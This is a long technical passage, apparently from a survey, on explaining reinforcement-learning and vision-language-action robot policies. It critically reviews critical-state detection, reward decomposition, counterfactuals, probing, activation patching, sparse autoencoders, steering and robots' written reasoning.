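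Pac-Man has at most four moves at any time, but Amir and Amir warn that the formula may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because the policy would never consider the worst one. For a robot arm, the worst action might be full torque in the wrong direction, where the critic's estimate is probably poor. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* uses the gap between the best and second-best action instead, but for torques this gap is zero everywhere, because there is always another torque almost identical to the best one.

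Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, avoid action values altogether. They record many runs of a policy and train a separate model to predict each run's final reward from its states and actions. The last stage of the model is a weighted sum over time steps,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is a number that the earlier stages compute for step $t$. A large weight $w_t$ marks an important step. In the basic version the weights are the same for every run, which suits a robot badly if it reaches the difficult part of its task at a different time in each run. Guo and colleagues also describe a version with separate weights for each run.

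EDGE works with continuous actions, and Guo and colleagues tested it on You-Shall-Not-Pass, a game in which one simulated humanoid tries to run past another. But the model learns from recordings in which nobody changed the actions, so it may pick out signs of success rather than causes. In one winning run, the steps it marked as important included the runner crossing the finish line, which is how the game defines a win. In a lost game of Pong, they were the last few steps, when the paddle missed the ball, though the mistake that left the paddle out of position may have come earlier.

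Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, do change the actions. They leave the original policy as it is and train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to replace the policy's action with a random one:

$$a_t^{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0,\\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if } m_t = 1.\end{cases}$$

The mask learns to keep the expected return $J$ as close as possible to the original, while randomising at least a fraction $c$ of the steps:

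$$\min\ \left|\,J(\pi_{\text{masked}}) - J(\pi)\,\right| \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[m_t] \ge c.$$

Without the second condition, the mask could leave every action unchanged. A step is important if the mask is likely to leave its action unchanged. In Pong, the important steps are those in which the ball approaches the paddle, much as in the earlier example of VIPER's weights. Across ten games, the masked policies' returns differed from the originals' by 5.2% on average and by 15% at most.

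To test the method, Cheng and colleagues replaced the policy's actions with random ones at 10% of the time steps. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the policy's winning rate fell by 36 percentage points when they chose the steps with StateMask, but by only 3 when they used EDGE. However, Guo and colleagues had reported a drop of 35 points for EDGE in the same game with a somewhat different attack. StateMask may well be better, but the size of its advantage seems to depend on the details of the test.

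Random actions also affect a robot differently than a video game character. Random torques push in both directions and largely cancel out over a few steps, so a heavy arm would do little more than tremble. StateMask therefore finds the moments when the arm needs control. It could miss a moment when a few random torques are harmless but a sustained push the wrong way would be disastrous. The gap in HIGHLIGHTS would reveal such a moment if the critic were accurate.

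| Method | What it compares | What the engineer needs | Continuous actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | The best and worst actions | A value of $Q$ for every action | Not directly |
| EDGE | Runs with different final rewards | Recorded states, actions and rewards | Yes |
| StateMask | The policy's action and a random one | Access to the policy's actions, and usually a simulator | Yes |

An accident investigator may have even less information than EDGE requires. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a model to predict returns from video alone, then identifies the frames that affect the prediction. Security footage of a robot could be enough if someone has already trained the model on many similar videos.

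### From critical states to a repaired policy

Guo and colleagues used critical steps to repair the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass. They replayed games it had lost, tried random actions at the five most important consecutive steps, and stored any that turned the loss into a win. The runner then used a stored action whenever it returned to a nearly identical state, which raised its win rate by 2.9 percentage points. This kind of repair relies on such states recurring, which is more likely in a simulator than on a real robot.

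Cheng and colleagues instead restarted training from the critical steps, so that the policy could practise them. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that this can harm performance, because a policy that practises only critical steps may get worse at the rest of the task. RICE therefore starts some training runs from critical states and others from the normal starting positions, and gives the policy a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

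They tested this on Reacher, the two-joint arm described at the beginning, and on a simulated car that had to cross a stream of traffic. The table gives the average final reward. For the random moments column, they followed the RICE procedure but picked the moments at random.

| Task | Before repair | Ordinary further training | Critical moments only | Normal starts and random moments | Normal starts and critical moments (RICE) |
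|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |

The arm's score of −5.79 over 50 steps is a penalty of about 0.116 per step, so its fingertip was on average at most 12 centimetres from the target. After the repair, the average distance was at most about 5 centimetres. But ordinary further training would have achieved nearly 90% of this improvement without any explanation. The driving result is better evidence that finding the critical states helped, since using random moments instead gave a much smaller improvement and practising critical moments alone made the car worse.

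Cheng and colleagues point out that a policy may already have learned the best action in a critical state, in which case more practice there is wasted. The method also depends on a simulator that can return to any chosen moment, and nobody can return a real car to the second before a collision.

### What did the robot stand to gain?

Critical states show when a choice mattered, but not what was at stake. Reward decomposition answers this by keeping the parts of the reward separate. If a designer has added up several rewards, such as one for progress and one for saving energy, the expected return divides in the same way:

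$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k(s,a), \qquad \Delta_k = Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,a').$$

Each $Q_k$ is the expected future total of one part of the reward, and $\Delta_k$ is the advantage of action $a$ over action $a'$ on that part alone.

Suppose that a walking robot can take a fast step or a slow one, with these invented values:

| Part of the reward | Fast step | Slow step | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 5 | −3 |
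| Fall risk | −4 | −1 | +3 |
| Energy | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | +1 |

The robot steps slowly because the lower fall risk and energy use outweigh the lost progress. The lower fall risk alone only cancels the lost progress, so the energy saving is what makes the slow step better. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, a value of −4 corresponds to roughly a 4% chance of falling, ignoring discounting. An attribution method could give the tilt sensor a high score, but its output wouldn't refer to falling.

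The parts must all be based on the same future behaviour. If engineers trained the parts separately, the progress estimate would be based on the robot sprinting from then on, and the energy estimate on the robot standing still. Their sum would then not describe any policy. Lu and colleagues therefore update every part on the assumption that the robot next takes the action with the highest combined value.

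Their robot arm had to pick up cubes rather than bowls, in a set order of colours, with blue ahead of red. It chose a point in the camera image, and conventional software carried out the grasp. In one scene the arm chose a blue cube over a red one:

| | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Difference | +0.540 | −0.229 | +0.311 |

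According to the explanation, the arm took the blue cube because of its colour, despite a lower value for shape. (Lu and colleagues report a shape difference of −0.279, which doesn't match their own values.) The colour part makes sense, but the shape part is puzzling because both objects are cubes. The difference in shape values may come from later rewards that the network predicted, or from estimation error. Either way, a person who reads 0.745 as "more like a cube" would be misled.

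Lu and colleagues chose whole grasps instead of torques because they think people care why a robot picks a plate over a bowl, and much less about how its joints move on the way. A single torque lasting 0.02 seconds also barely changes the expected return, so errors in the estimates could easily be larger than the differences that the explanation reports.

Engineers can't reliably infer a robot's priorities from the reward formula alone, because a large reward has little influence if the policy rarely manages to get it. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Pac-Man policies earned 1 point for an ordinary pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost, but their preferences didn't directly match these rewards. The researchers had to watch full games and inspect the action values to find out what the policies preferred.

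*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) further divides each part by when the policy is expected to collect it. For the walking robot, this would separate the risk of falling on the next step from the risk of falling ten steps later. An operator might need to intervene in the first case but could keep watching in the second.

### What would have changed the action?

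A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change of situation that would have led to a different action. For a policy with a fixed set of moves, *STACHE* (2025) defines it as the nearest state $s'$ in which the policy chooses differently:

$$s^* \in \arg\min_{s'\,:\,\pi(s') \neq \pi(s_0)} d(s', s_0).$$

This definition is useless for torques, because even a tiny change in the input almost always changes the torque slightly. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) notes that how much the output must differ depends on the context. The person asking therefore has to name a range of outputs, such as "any torque that pushes backwards".

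The readable one-joint controller from earlier produced a torque of 0.5 from an error of 0.4 radians and a velocity of 0.6 radians per second. The smallest change that brings the torque to zero lowers the error by 0.24 and raises the velocity by 0.06. The explanation would be that the motor would have stopped pushing if the joint had been a little closer to its target and moving slightly faster. Even here, the answer depends on the convention of counting a change of one radian as equal in size to a change of one radian per second.

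Realistic counterfactuals are harder to find for robots with many sensors. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (Remman and Lekkas, 2025) studied a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that uses a laser to measure its distance to the nearest object in 180 directions. Neighbouring readings usually come from the same object, but a general-purpose program that searched for a counterfactual by changing the readings directly produced scattered distances that looked like noise. No room could produce such readings, and occlusion has the same problem when sensors overlap.

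Remman and Lekkas therefore searched over obstacles instead of readings. Their program places virtual circles and rectangles around the robot, calculates what the laser would measure, and feeds the result to the policy. For each direction $i$, the new reading is

$$d_i = \min(b_i, c_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the original distance and $c_i$ is the distance to the virtual obstacle. The program keeps the arrangements whose outputs come closest to the requested range, varies them, and repeats this for up to 100 rounds.

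Remman and Lekkas tried the program on the real robot in a room with no obstacles and the goal straight ahead. The program searched for a change that would make the robot reverse, and found that an obstacle directly in front of it would do so. The search took 205 seconds. They then placed a cardboard box in a similar position, and the robot began by reversing, as predicted.

Next they tried to make the robot crash. The policy's action was to reverse when a large box stood in front of the robot, and they searched for a change that would make it drive forward. Oddly, the program returned a counterfactual with more obstacles in front. When they added a small box, the robot moved forward at first, but then manoeuvred back and forth and drove around both boxes. The counterfactual had correctly predicted one action, but not what the robot would do next.

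The third test concerned the robot's habit of turning left. In a simulated scene with a box 2.5 metres ahead, Remman and Lekkas asked what would make it turn right. All 100 counterfactuals added an obstacle on the left. They conclude that the robot turns left by default and would turn right only if something were in the way. The test doesn't support "only", because the program could add an obstacle but couldn't move the goal or remove the box. The counterfactuals also don't explain how the habit arose in training.

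A counterfactual can be possible but still unhelpful, because two states that look alike may be many actions apart, such as positions on either side of a glass wall. *RACCER* (2023) therefore favours counterfactuals that the policy would be likely to reach in a few actions. This suits a question such as "why didn't the robot go to the door?" but is less suited to accident investigation, where the change of interest is often something the robot could not have caused, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

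### What should it have done instead?

Counterfactuals can also change the actions and leave the starting situation alone. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for the sequence of actions closest to the recorded one that would have earned a higher return. They measure closeness by

$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta},$$

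where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tested the method on Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft fires its engines to land, and on insulin doses for simulated patients.

The formula favours adjusting engines that were already firing. With $\delta = 0.01$, raising a thrust from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.2 to the distance, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 10. An investigator who wants to know whether the spacecraft should have fired a different engine might prefer another measure.

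Dong and colleagues find these sequences by training a new policy, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. *BXRL* (2026) describes a related method, which Deshmukh and colleagues introduced in 2023, for finding the smallest change to the whole policy that would reach a chosen return. *BXRL* proposes using it for specific behaviours too. For a driving policy, the method might show that reducing collisions requires slowing down more often when another vehicle is close ahead, and changing almost nothing in other situations. An engineer would then know what to correct, but not why the original policy drove too fast.

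## What can be learned from inside the network?

When a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy had the wrong position for the bowl or began closing too early. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* to argue for examining a network's activations, the values its units compute for each input. Engineers can record activations and change them while the robot is moving. A recording can show that the network contains information such as the bowl's position. Engineers have to change that information to find out whether the robot's movements depend on it.

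### Linear probes

A linear probe is a formula that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations $h$ of one layer:

$$\hat{y} = w^{\top}h + b.$$

To test whether a layer contains the distance to the bowl, an engineer records the layer's activations and the true distance, fits $w$ and $b$ on some of the runs, and checks the predictions on the others. If the predictions are accurate, a weighted sum of the activations can extract the distance. The layer may still contain the distance in a more complicated form even if the predictions are poor.

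Suppose a layer has two units. One computes the error in a joint's angle and the other the brightness of the room, and the torque is twice the first unit's value. A probe could read the brightness perfectly, even though brightness has no effect on the torque.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found something similar in vision-language-action models. A probe on each model's late layers classified the type of prompt the model had received, such as a correct one or one that forbade the task, with over 99% accuracy. But when the researchers told one model, π0.5, not to do a task, it still did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

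The prompt affects behaviour considerably, although Grant and colleagues conclude that it has little effect. With an empty prompt, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly obvious, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where it doesn't. The model's behaviour apparently depended on the description of the task but not on the word "don't". Success fell much less when Shi and colleagues blocked the prompt only while π0.5 computed its actions, perhaps because information from the text had already spread to other parts of the network.

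The *Not All Features Are Created Equal* website also reports that probes predict the robot's actions almost perfectly, and that their accuracy drops to zero once the researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations. It presents this as confirmation of causality. But removing the direction means replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w^{\top}h' = 0.$$

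The same probe then predicts $b$ for every input, so it has to fail whether or not the policy uses that direction. A change in the robot's movements would be better evidence that the policy uses it. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues study which features a linear formula can read. Grant and colleagues report that Buurmeijer's team also changed how a real arm grasped, and which object it chose, by making small adjustments based on such formulas.

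### Copying activations between tasks

In activation patching, researchers record a network's activations in one run and copy some of them into another. If the behaviour changes towards that of the first run, the copied activations were enough to cause the change. In the two-unit example, copying the brightness from a darker room wouldn't change the torque, but copying the joint error would. However, patching doesn't show what the copied activations represent, and mixing two runs can produce a network state that would never occur naturally.

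Grant and colleagues used patching to test whether a policy heads for an object or for the place where the object used to be. The two nearly always coincide in the training data. π0.5 consists of a large vision-language network, which processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller "action expert", which outputs the movements. The researchers recorded the action expert's activations while the robot did task A. Then they gave the policy the scene and instruction for task B and, at every time step, overwrote the activations of two layers with the recorded ones.

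They measured the result by comparing each movement with the movements in ordinary runs of A and B. If $\Delta_t$ is the similarity to A minus the similarity to B, the override rate is

$$\Pr\left[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\middle|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\right],$$

which leaves out near-ties. π0.5 repeated the path of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes.

| Model | Runs | Override rate | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
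| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The last two rates are close to what chance would give, so they don't show half an effect. When Grant and colleagues inserted random activations of the same size into π0.5, the override rate was 50% in one test and 45.5% in a larger one, not far from 52.1%. The rates also vary widely with the part of the model patched and the measure used. For SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6% when they patched the action expert and 25.6% when they patched the vision-language part. For GR00T, it was 6.7% overall when they compared end-effector velocity instead. X-VLA's 99.8% excludes the 60% of time steps that were near-ties. With all time steps counted, the rates for the top three models range from 52.8% to 99.6%.

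The 99.6% figure for π0.5 shows that the patched activations specify a particular path, but not that the model normally ignores where things are. The patched layers are the last two of the action expert's 18, so the new scene had little chance to influence the movement afterwards. Similarly, a robot replaying recorded motor commands would repeat its old path in any room.

The physical experiment supports this reading. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 further for a UR10e, an industrial arm, and copied activations between two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. Given the toy instruction and activations from the block task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs. Given the block instruction and activations from the toy task, it moved the toy in 18 of 26. Without copied activations, or with random ones, it almost never did the task that didn't match its instruction.

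Then they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs with copied activations, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper on the wrong block or on nothing, and released there. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so the ordinary policy could use its cameras to find the moved object.

### Why do a few centimetres matter?

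Robots that run these models can fail after very small changes. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that reliably put a tin of soup in a basket, but put the soup on the floor when they moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They also cite a benchmark in which small changes to the positions of objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero, and the success rate of π0.5 to at most 38%.

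They attribute this to the policies running motor programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. The patching results support part of this explanation. By the last layers, π0.5 has a path to a position rather than a target to locate in the scene, so those layers are unlikely to correct a wrong position. The wrong position must come from earlier in the network, but patching the last two layers can't show where.

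Huang and colleagues (2026) saw similar failures on physical robots and blamed changes to the visual part of the network during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues reply that the fault must come later, because their probes still work with over 99% accuracy. But those probes identified prompts, not object positions. To decide between the two explanations, an engineer could train a probe on many basket positions to read the basket's position from the visual layers, then move the basket. If the probe still gave the old position, the fault would probably be in the visual layers. If it gave the new one, some later part of the network would be failing to use it.

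Another of their experiments reveals more about how the models normally work, because the later layers could still use the scene. They removed the instruction and edited the vision-language part at the positions where the instruction's words would have been. This restored the right goal in four of the five models, while random edits and edits taken from other tasks did not.

### Sparse autoencoders

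A probe can find only what an engineer has thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder searches for recurring patterns without labels. Researchers use it because networks seem to represent more quantities than a layer has units, so that each unit mixes several of them. It describes an activation $x$ as a sum of directions $u_i$, called features, with strengths $\alpha_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i .$$

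Training looks for directions that reproduce the activations well while keeping most strengths at zero. The version that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues use minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i(x),$$

where a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at once.

Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has learned three features: (1, 0) for "gripper near the bowl", (0, 1) for "gripper closing" and (0.6, 0.8) for "arm moving down". It could reproduce the activation (0.6, 0.8) with the third feature at strength 1, or with the first two at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Training favours the third feature alone because the total strength is lower. If the network had combined the first two, this description would be wrong despite reproducing the activation perfectly.

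Even a nearly perfect reproduction of a network's activations can lose what the robot needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations in a middle layer of OpenVLA with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which captured 99.9% of their variance. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA outputs each part of a movement as one of 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it output the wrong one, and such errors add up as the robot moves. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, still succeeded in more than 95% of runs after the same kind of replacement.

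### What do the features mean?

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the moments when it is most active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found a feature in π0.5 that was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. They caution on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to a single human concept, so they also add the feature's direction to the activations and check whether the robot's behavior matches the name. When they did this with the pre-grasp feature, the simulated arm hovered over the object without picking it up. Many features with equally clear names had weak or unpredictable effects.

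Swann and colleagues also concluded that most features are memorised, meaning they respond to a particular scene or demonstration. They labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest based on statistics such as the share of recordings in which a feature was active. For one layer of π0.5, the classifier labelled 98.4% of features as memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks. After fine-tuning on DROID, a much more varied collection of real-robot recordings, the share was 94.9%.

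Ahmed, Nag and colleagues dispute this. Swann's group had averaged the activations from all the image patches and words at each time step, which could blur general features together. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues kept them separate and chose each feature's name from a fixed list of concepts, using

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{times active while the concept is true}}{\text{times active}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{times active while the concept is true}}{\text{times the concept is true}}.$$

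If a feature is active 100 times and the gripper is near the bowl in 95 of them, its precision for "near the bowl" is 95%. If the gripper is near the bowl 500 times in total, the feature's recall is 19%. A feature kept its name only if it also passed when tested on new recordings. Many did, including on a task that wasn't used to name them.

Both groups may be right, because they test different things. A feature's name can still fit in new runs of familiar tasks even if the model relies mostly on features tied to particular scenes. Swann and colleagues think their percentages are most useful for comparing models and datasets.

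The names also let Ahmed, Nag and colleagues describe failures as they happen. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, their program reports that the gripper is closing early. On π0.5 it detected failures about as well as a program using the full activations, with half the false alarms. But they used interventions to test only the features for decisions, such as closing the gripper. If the network doesn't use the "near the bowl" feature, the description could be wrong about the cause.

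### Changing features while the robot moves

Other researchers have changed activations to influence the robot's behaviour, which is called steering. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed the activations of individual neurons. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) used features that each span several directions. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, moved activations towards those of successful runs.

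| Study | Models | Change to the activations | Tested on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | Fixed chosen neurons at a set value | Simulation, UR5 arm | "Slow" and "low" neurons worked on the UR5; "fast" and "high" did little |
| Swann and colleagues | π0.5 | Added one feature | Simulation | The arm hovered over objects or skipped the grasp |
| Jin and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0.5 | Silenced or scaled one feature | Simulation, Mobile ALOHA robot | OpenVLA's success fell from 68.0% to 48.8%; π0.5 often failed completely |
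| *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* | MolmoAct2, π0.5 | Changed two or three features for an object's name | 60 trials; a real arm for the retraining test | The robot completed the task with the other object in 93.3% of trials |
| Miao and colleagues | π0.5, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5, Diffusion Policy | Moved activations towards those of successful runs | Simulation, real arms | Success rose by over 20 percentage points in simulation and over 40 on real arms |
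| Grant and colleagues | π0.5 and four others | Copied activations from another task | Simulation, UR10e arm | π0.5 repeated the other task's path in 99.6% of episodes |

Häon and colleagues chose neurons by meaning. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to its layer's output, and comparing that vector with the model's vocabulary gives a list of related words. Holding the "low" neurons at a fixed activation made the UR5 carry a toy penguin lower. This worked better than adding the word "low" to the prompt. The speed test is weaker evidence because the researchers computed the slower movements but had the robot carry out the ordinary ones, so they didn't observe how it would have behaved when slowed.

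Jin and colleagues looked for features whose activity changed at recurring events, such as a grasp. Silencing these features reduced OpenVLA's success, while silencing random ones did not. The features weren't specific to one task, because silencing them harmed other tasks almost as much. In π0.5, silencing one highly ranked feature in the action expert reduced success from 96.4% to between 0 and 15.2%. Silencing one in the vision-language part had little effect, perhaps because other features there compensated for it.

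Strengthening one feature in π0.5's action expert made the simulated arm lift a bowl about 6 centimetres higher and still complete the task every time, which shows that a single feature can adjust a movement without ruining it. The researchers had picked this feature at random, so they had not needed their method of ranking features to find it.

The October work lets each feature have several coordinates, because some quantities can't be represented along a single direction. A gripper's position in space, for example, has three coordinates, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder may split it into many features that each cover a small region. The researchers told a robot to pick up one object, such as an apple, and changed the features for that word so that it would pick up another, such as a banana. The robot completed the task with the second object in 93.3% of trials, compared with 75.0% when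 they used an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

They also traced a behaviour to its training data. One feature in π0.5 was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp. They retrained the model without learning from the actions around the moments in DROID when this feature was strongly active, which made up 1.38% of the training data. When they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp, the retrained model took 12.93 seconds to reopen it instead of 3.13, or 14.25 instead of 1.89 in another set of their figures. The retrained model still completed ordinary tasks.

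Miao and colleagues needed only 15 runs of each task, some successful and some not. They changed each activation $h$ to

$$h' = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\,C h,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. The matrix $C$ preserves directions that are prominent in successful runs and suppresses those prominent in failures. The gains are impressive, but in two of the three simulated benchmarks the researchers used partly trained models, because the finished ones rarely failed. The method also repairs a policy without identifying what was wrong with it.

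All the models in the table learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. This may explain some of the findings, because a policy trained on a few hundred demonstrations in similar scenes can do well by memorising them. None of these studies shows how a superhuman controller trained by reinforcement learning works internally.

### Planning in a Sokoban agent

The best evidence of what can be learned from inside a network still comes from games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Reinforcement learning has produced agents that play it well without being programmed to plan ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether one of these agents had learned to plan anyway.

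Bush and colleagues first guessed what a plan would have to contain. They then trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and which way. The probes predicted much more accurately from the agent's activations than from the picture of the board alone. The researchers could then use them to watch plans form before the agent moved. The plans often grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had to wait before its first move.

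Probing showed only that the agent's activations contained information about its future moves. To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to make the plan follow the long route, and the agent usually took it. Few studies of robot policies have tested a whole plan in this way.

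The agent was also unusually easy to study. Its network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of a plan. A network that controls a robot arm has no separate set of activations for each position the arm might move to. The researchers also had to guess the form of the plan in advance, which is harder for continuous movements.

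In another experiment, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned by reinforcement to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always near the top right corner during training, and the agent sometimes went there later even when the cheese was elsewhere, like the CoinRun agent that ran past its coin. The researchers found 11 groups of units that tracked the cheese's position, and could partly redirect the agent to other places by changing those units' values. The agent had both a habit of going to the corner and a representation of the cheese, which explains the failure in more detail than the CoinRun tests did.

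### Can people learn from AlphaZero?

In 2022, McGrath and colleagues used probes to show that AlphaZero's network had come to represent many concepts from human chess, even though it learned the game without human games. But probing only for concepts that people already know can't reveal what makes AlphaZero better than people.

Schut and colleagues tried to find the unfamiliar ones, in a study that appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. Then they searched for a direction $v$ in the activations that separated the two at each step:

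$$v^{\top} z_t^{\text{preferred}} > v^{\top} z_t^{\text{worse}} .$$

Many such directions are useless, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a direction only if training a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it helped that version choose AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. They also required activations from AlphaZero's own games to represent the direction better than activations from human games did.

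Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to further examples, then attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. This is the most direct evidence so far that people can learn from the inside of a superhuman policy.

This evidence is also limited. All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, so the experiment can't show how much they learned from the concepts and how much from practising with positions that suited AlphaZero's style. The researchers used the network's activations to choose good examples of the concepts but didn't describe the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work out what the examples had in common.

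A coach could try the same with the table tennis robot Ace by showing players the rallies in which an unfamiliar direction in its network was especially active. The players would have a harder task than the grandmasters, who can make any move that AlphaZero makes, because nobody can copy a stroke that depends on reacting in 20 milliseconds. The lessons would probably have to be about where to stand and which shot to choose.

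## Can a robot say in words why it acts?

An operator can immediately understand a sentence like "slowing down for the pedestrian", but not a heat map or a direction in a network's activations. Some robots and cars already produce such sentences. They use three main designs, which differ in how much a sentence reveals about the movement.

### Words after the movement

In the simplest design, a separate language model describes what the robot did. The description comes after the movement and can't affect it, so the two are linked only by the evidence the model receives. If the model receives only video, it has no more information than a bystander. Suppose an arm stops as a hand comes near, but only because its elbow has reached the end of its range. The model would probably attribute the stop to the hand. Engineers can also supply attribution scores or activations, but any errors in those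 can end up in the description.

A single network can have the same weakness. OmniDrive, a driving model, writes about the scene, but the part that plans its path doesn't receive the text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) excludes OmniDrive from its experiments for this reason. OmniDrive's text and path may still agree, because both depend on the same images.

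### Words before the movement

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a version of OpenVLA to write text before it acts. The model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current step, names a direction such as "move left", and gives the positions of the gripper and the objects in the image. Then it outputs the movement. The text becomes part of the network's input, so it can influence the movement. But the network also receives the image, so the movement may not depend on the text.

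The people who recorded the training demonstrations steered the arm remotely and did not write down their reasons. Zawalski and colleagues therefore inferred each direction of movement from the arm's next four steps and had Gemini, a language model, write a plan and reasons to fit the movements. The policy learned to imitate plausible reasons for other people's movements rather than to report its own computation.

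Writing raised the arm's success rate from 44% to 66% with a familiar camera view and from 30% to 64% with an unfamiliar one. It also made some failures easier to diagnose. When the arm reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, the text showed that the policy had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver.

Correcting the words gave the best evidence that they mattered. An operator could interrupt each run once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT used the remark to rewrite the text, and the policy continued from the new version. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80%. Zawalski and colleagues still warn that the policy could write one plan and carry out another.

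A higher success rate alone doesn't show that a robot uses the reasoning it writes. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) left the written reasoning out of some training examples, then ran the policy without having it write any. It succeeded in 89.4% of runs on 90 simulated tasks, compared with 90.8% for a policy that always wrote its reasoning before acting. Learning to write the reasoning had apparently improved the policy's actions even when it wrote none. On a real arm with more varied tasks, writing during the run still helped, mainly by preventing collisions and grasps of the wrong object.

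### A planner that writes and a controller that moves

In the third design, a language model writes an instruction such as "pick up the soup", and a faster learned controller carries it out. *C-CoT* (2026) gives VLM-MPC and Senna as examples from driving. The words are linked to the movement because the controller receives them as an instruction. That link is lost if the controller does not follow the instruction, as happened with π0.5 when its prompt prohibited a task.

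A written plan is also an unreliable explanation if the controller receives something other than the words. The system in *ThinkAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compresses its written plan into a list of numbers for the controller, so an operator who reads the plan can't be sure what the controller received. The table tennis robot Ace avoids this problem, because a program could translate its instruction on aim and spin into "topspin to the backhand corner". This would state the instruction accurately, but it wouldn't explain the stroke.

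Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, studied a single network that alternates between writing a plan and moving. On familiar tasks its plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry them out. They had the network propose ten movement sequences, simulated the outcome of each, and used another model, GPT-4o, to identify which outcomes matched the plan. The robot executed the first match. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% on new combinations of them. The plan then predicted the robot's movements better, but the network itself hadn't changed. A real robot would need a good model of its surroundings in place of the simulator.

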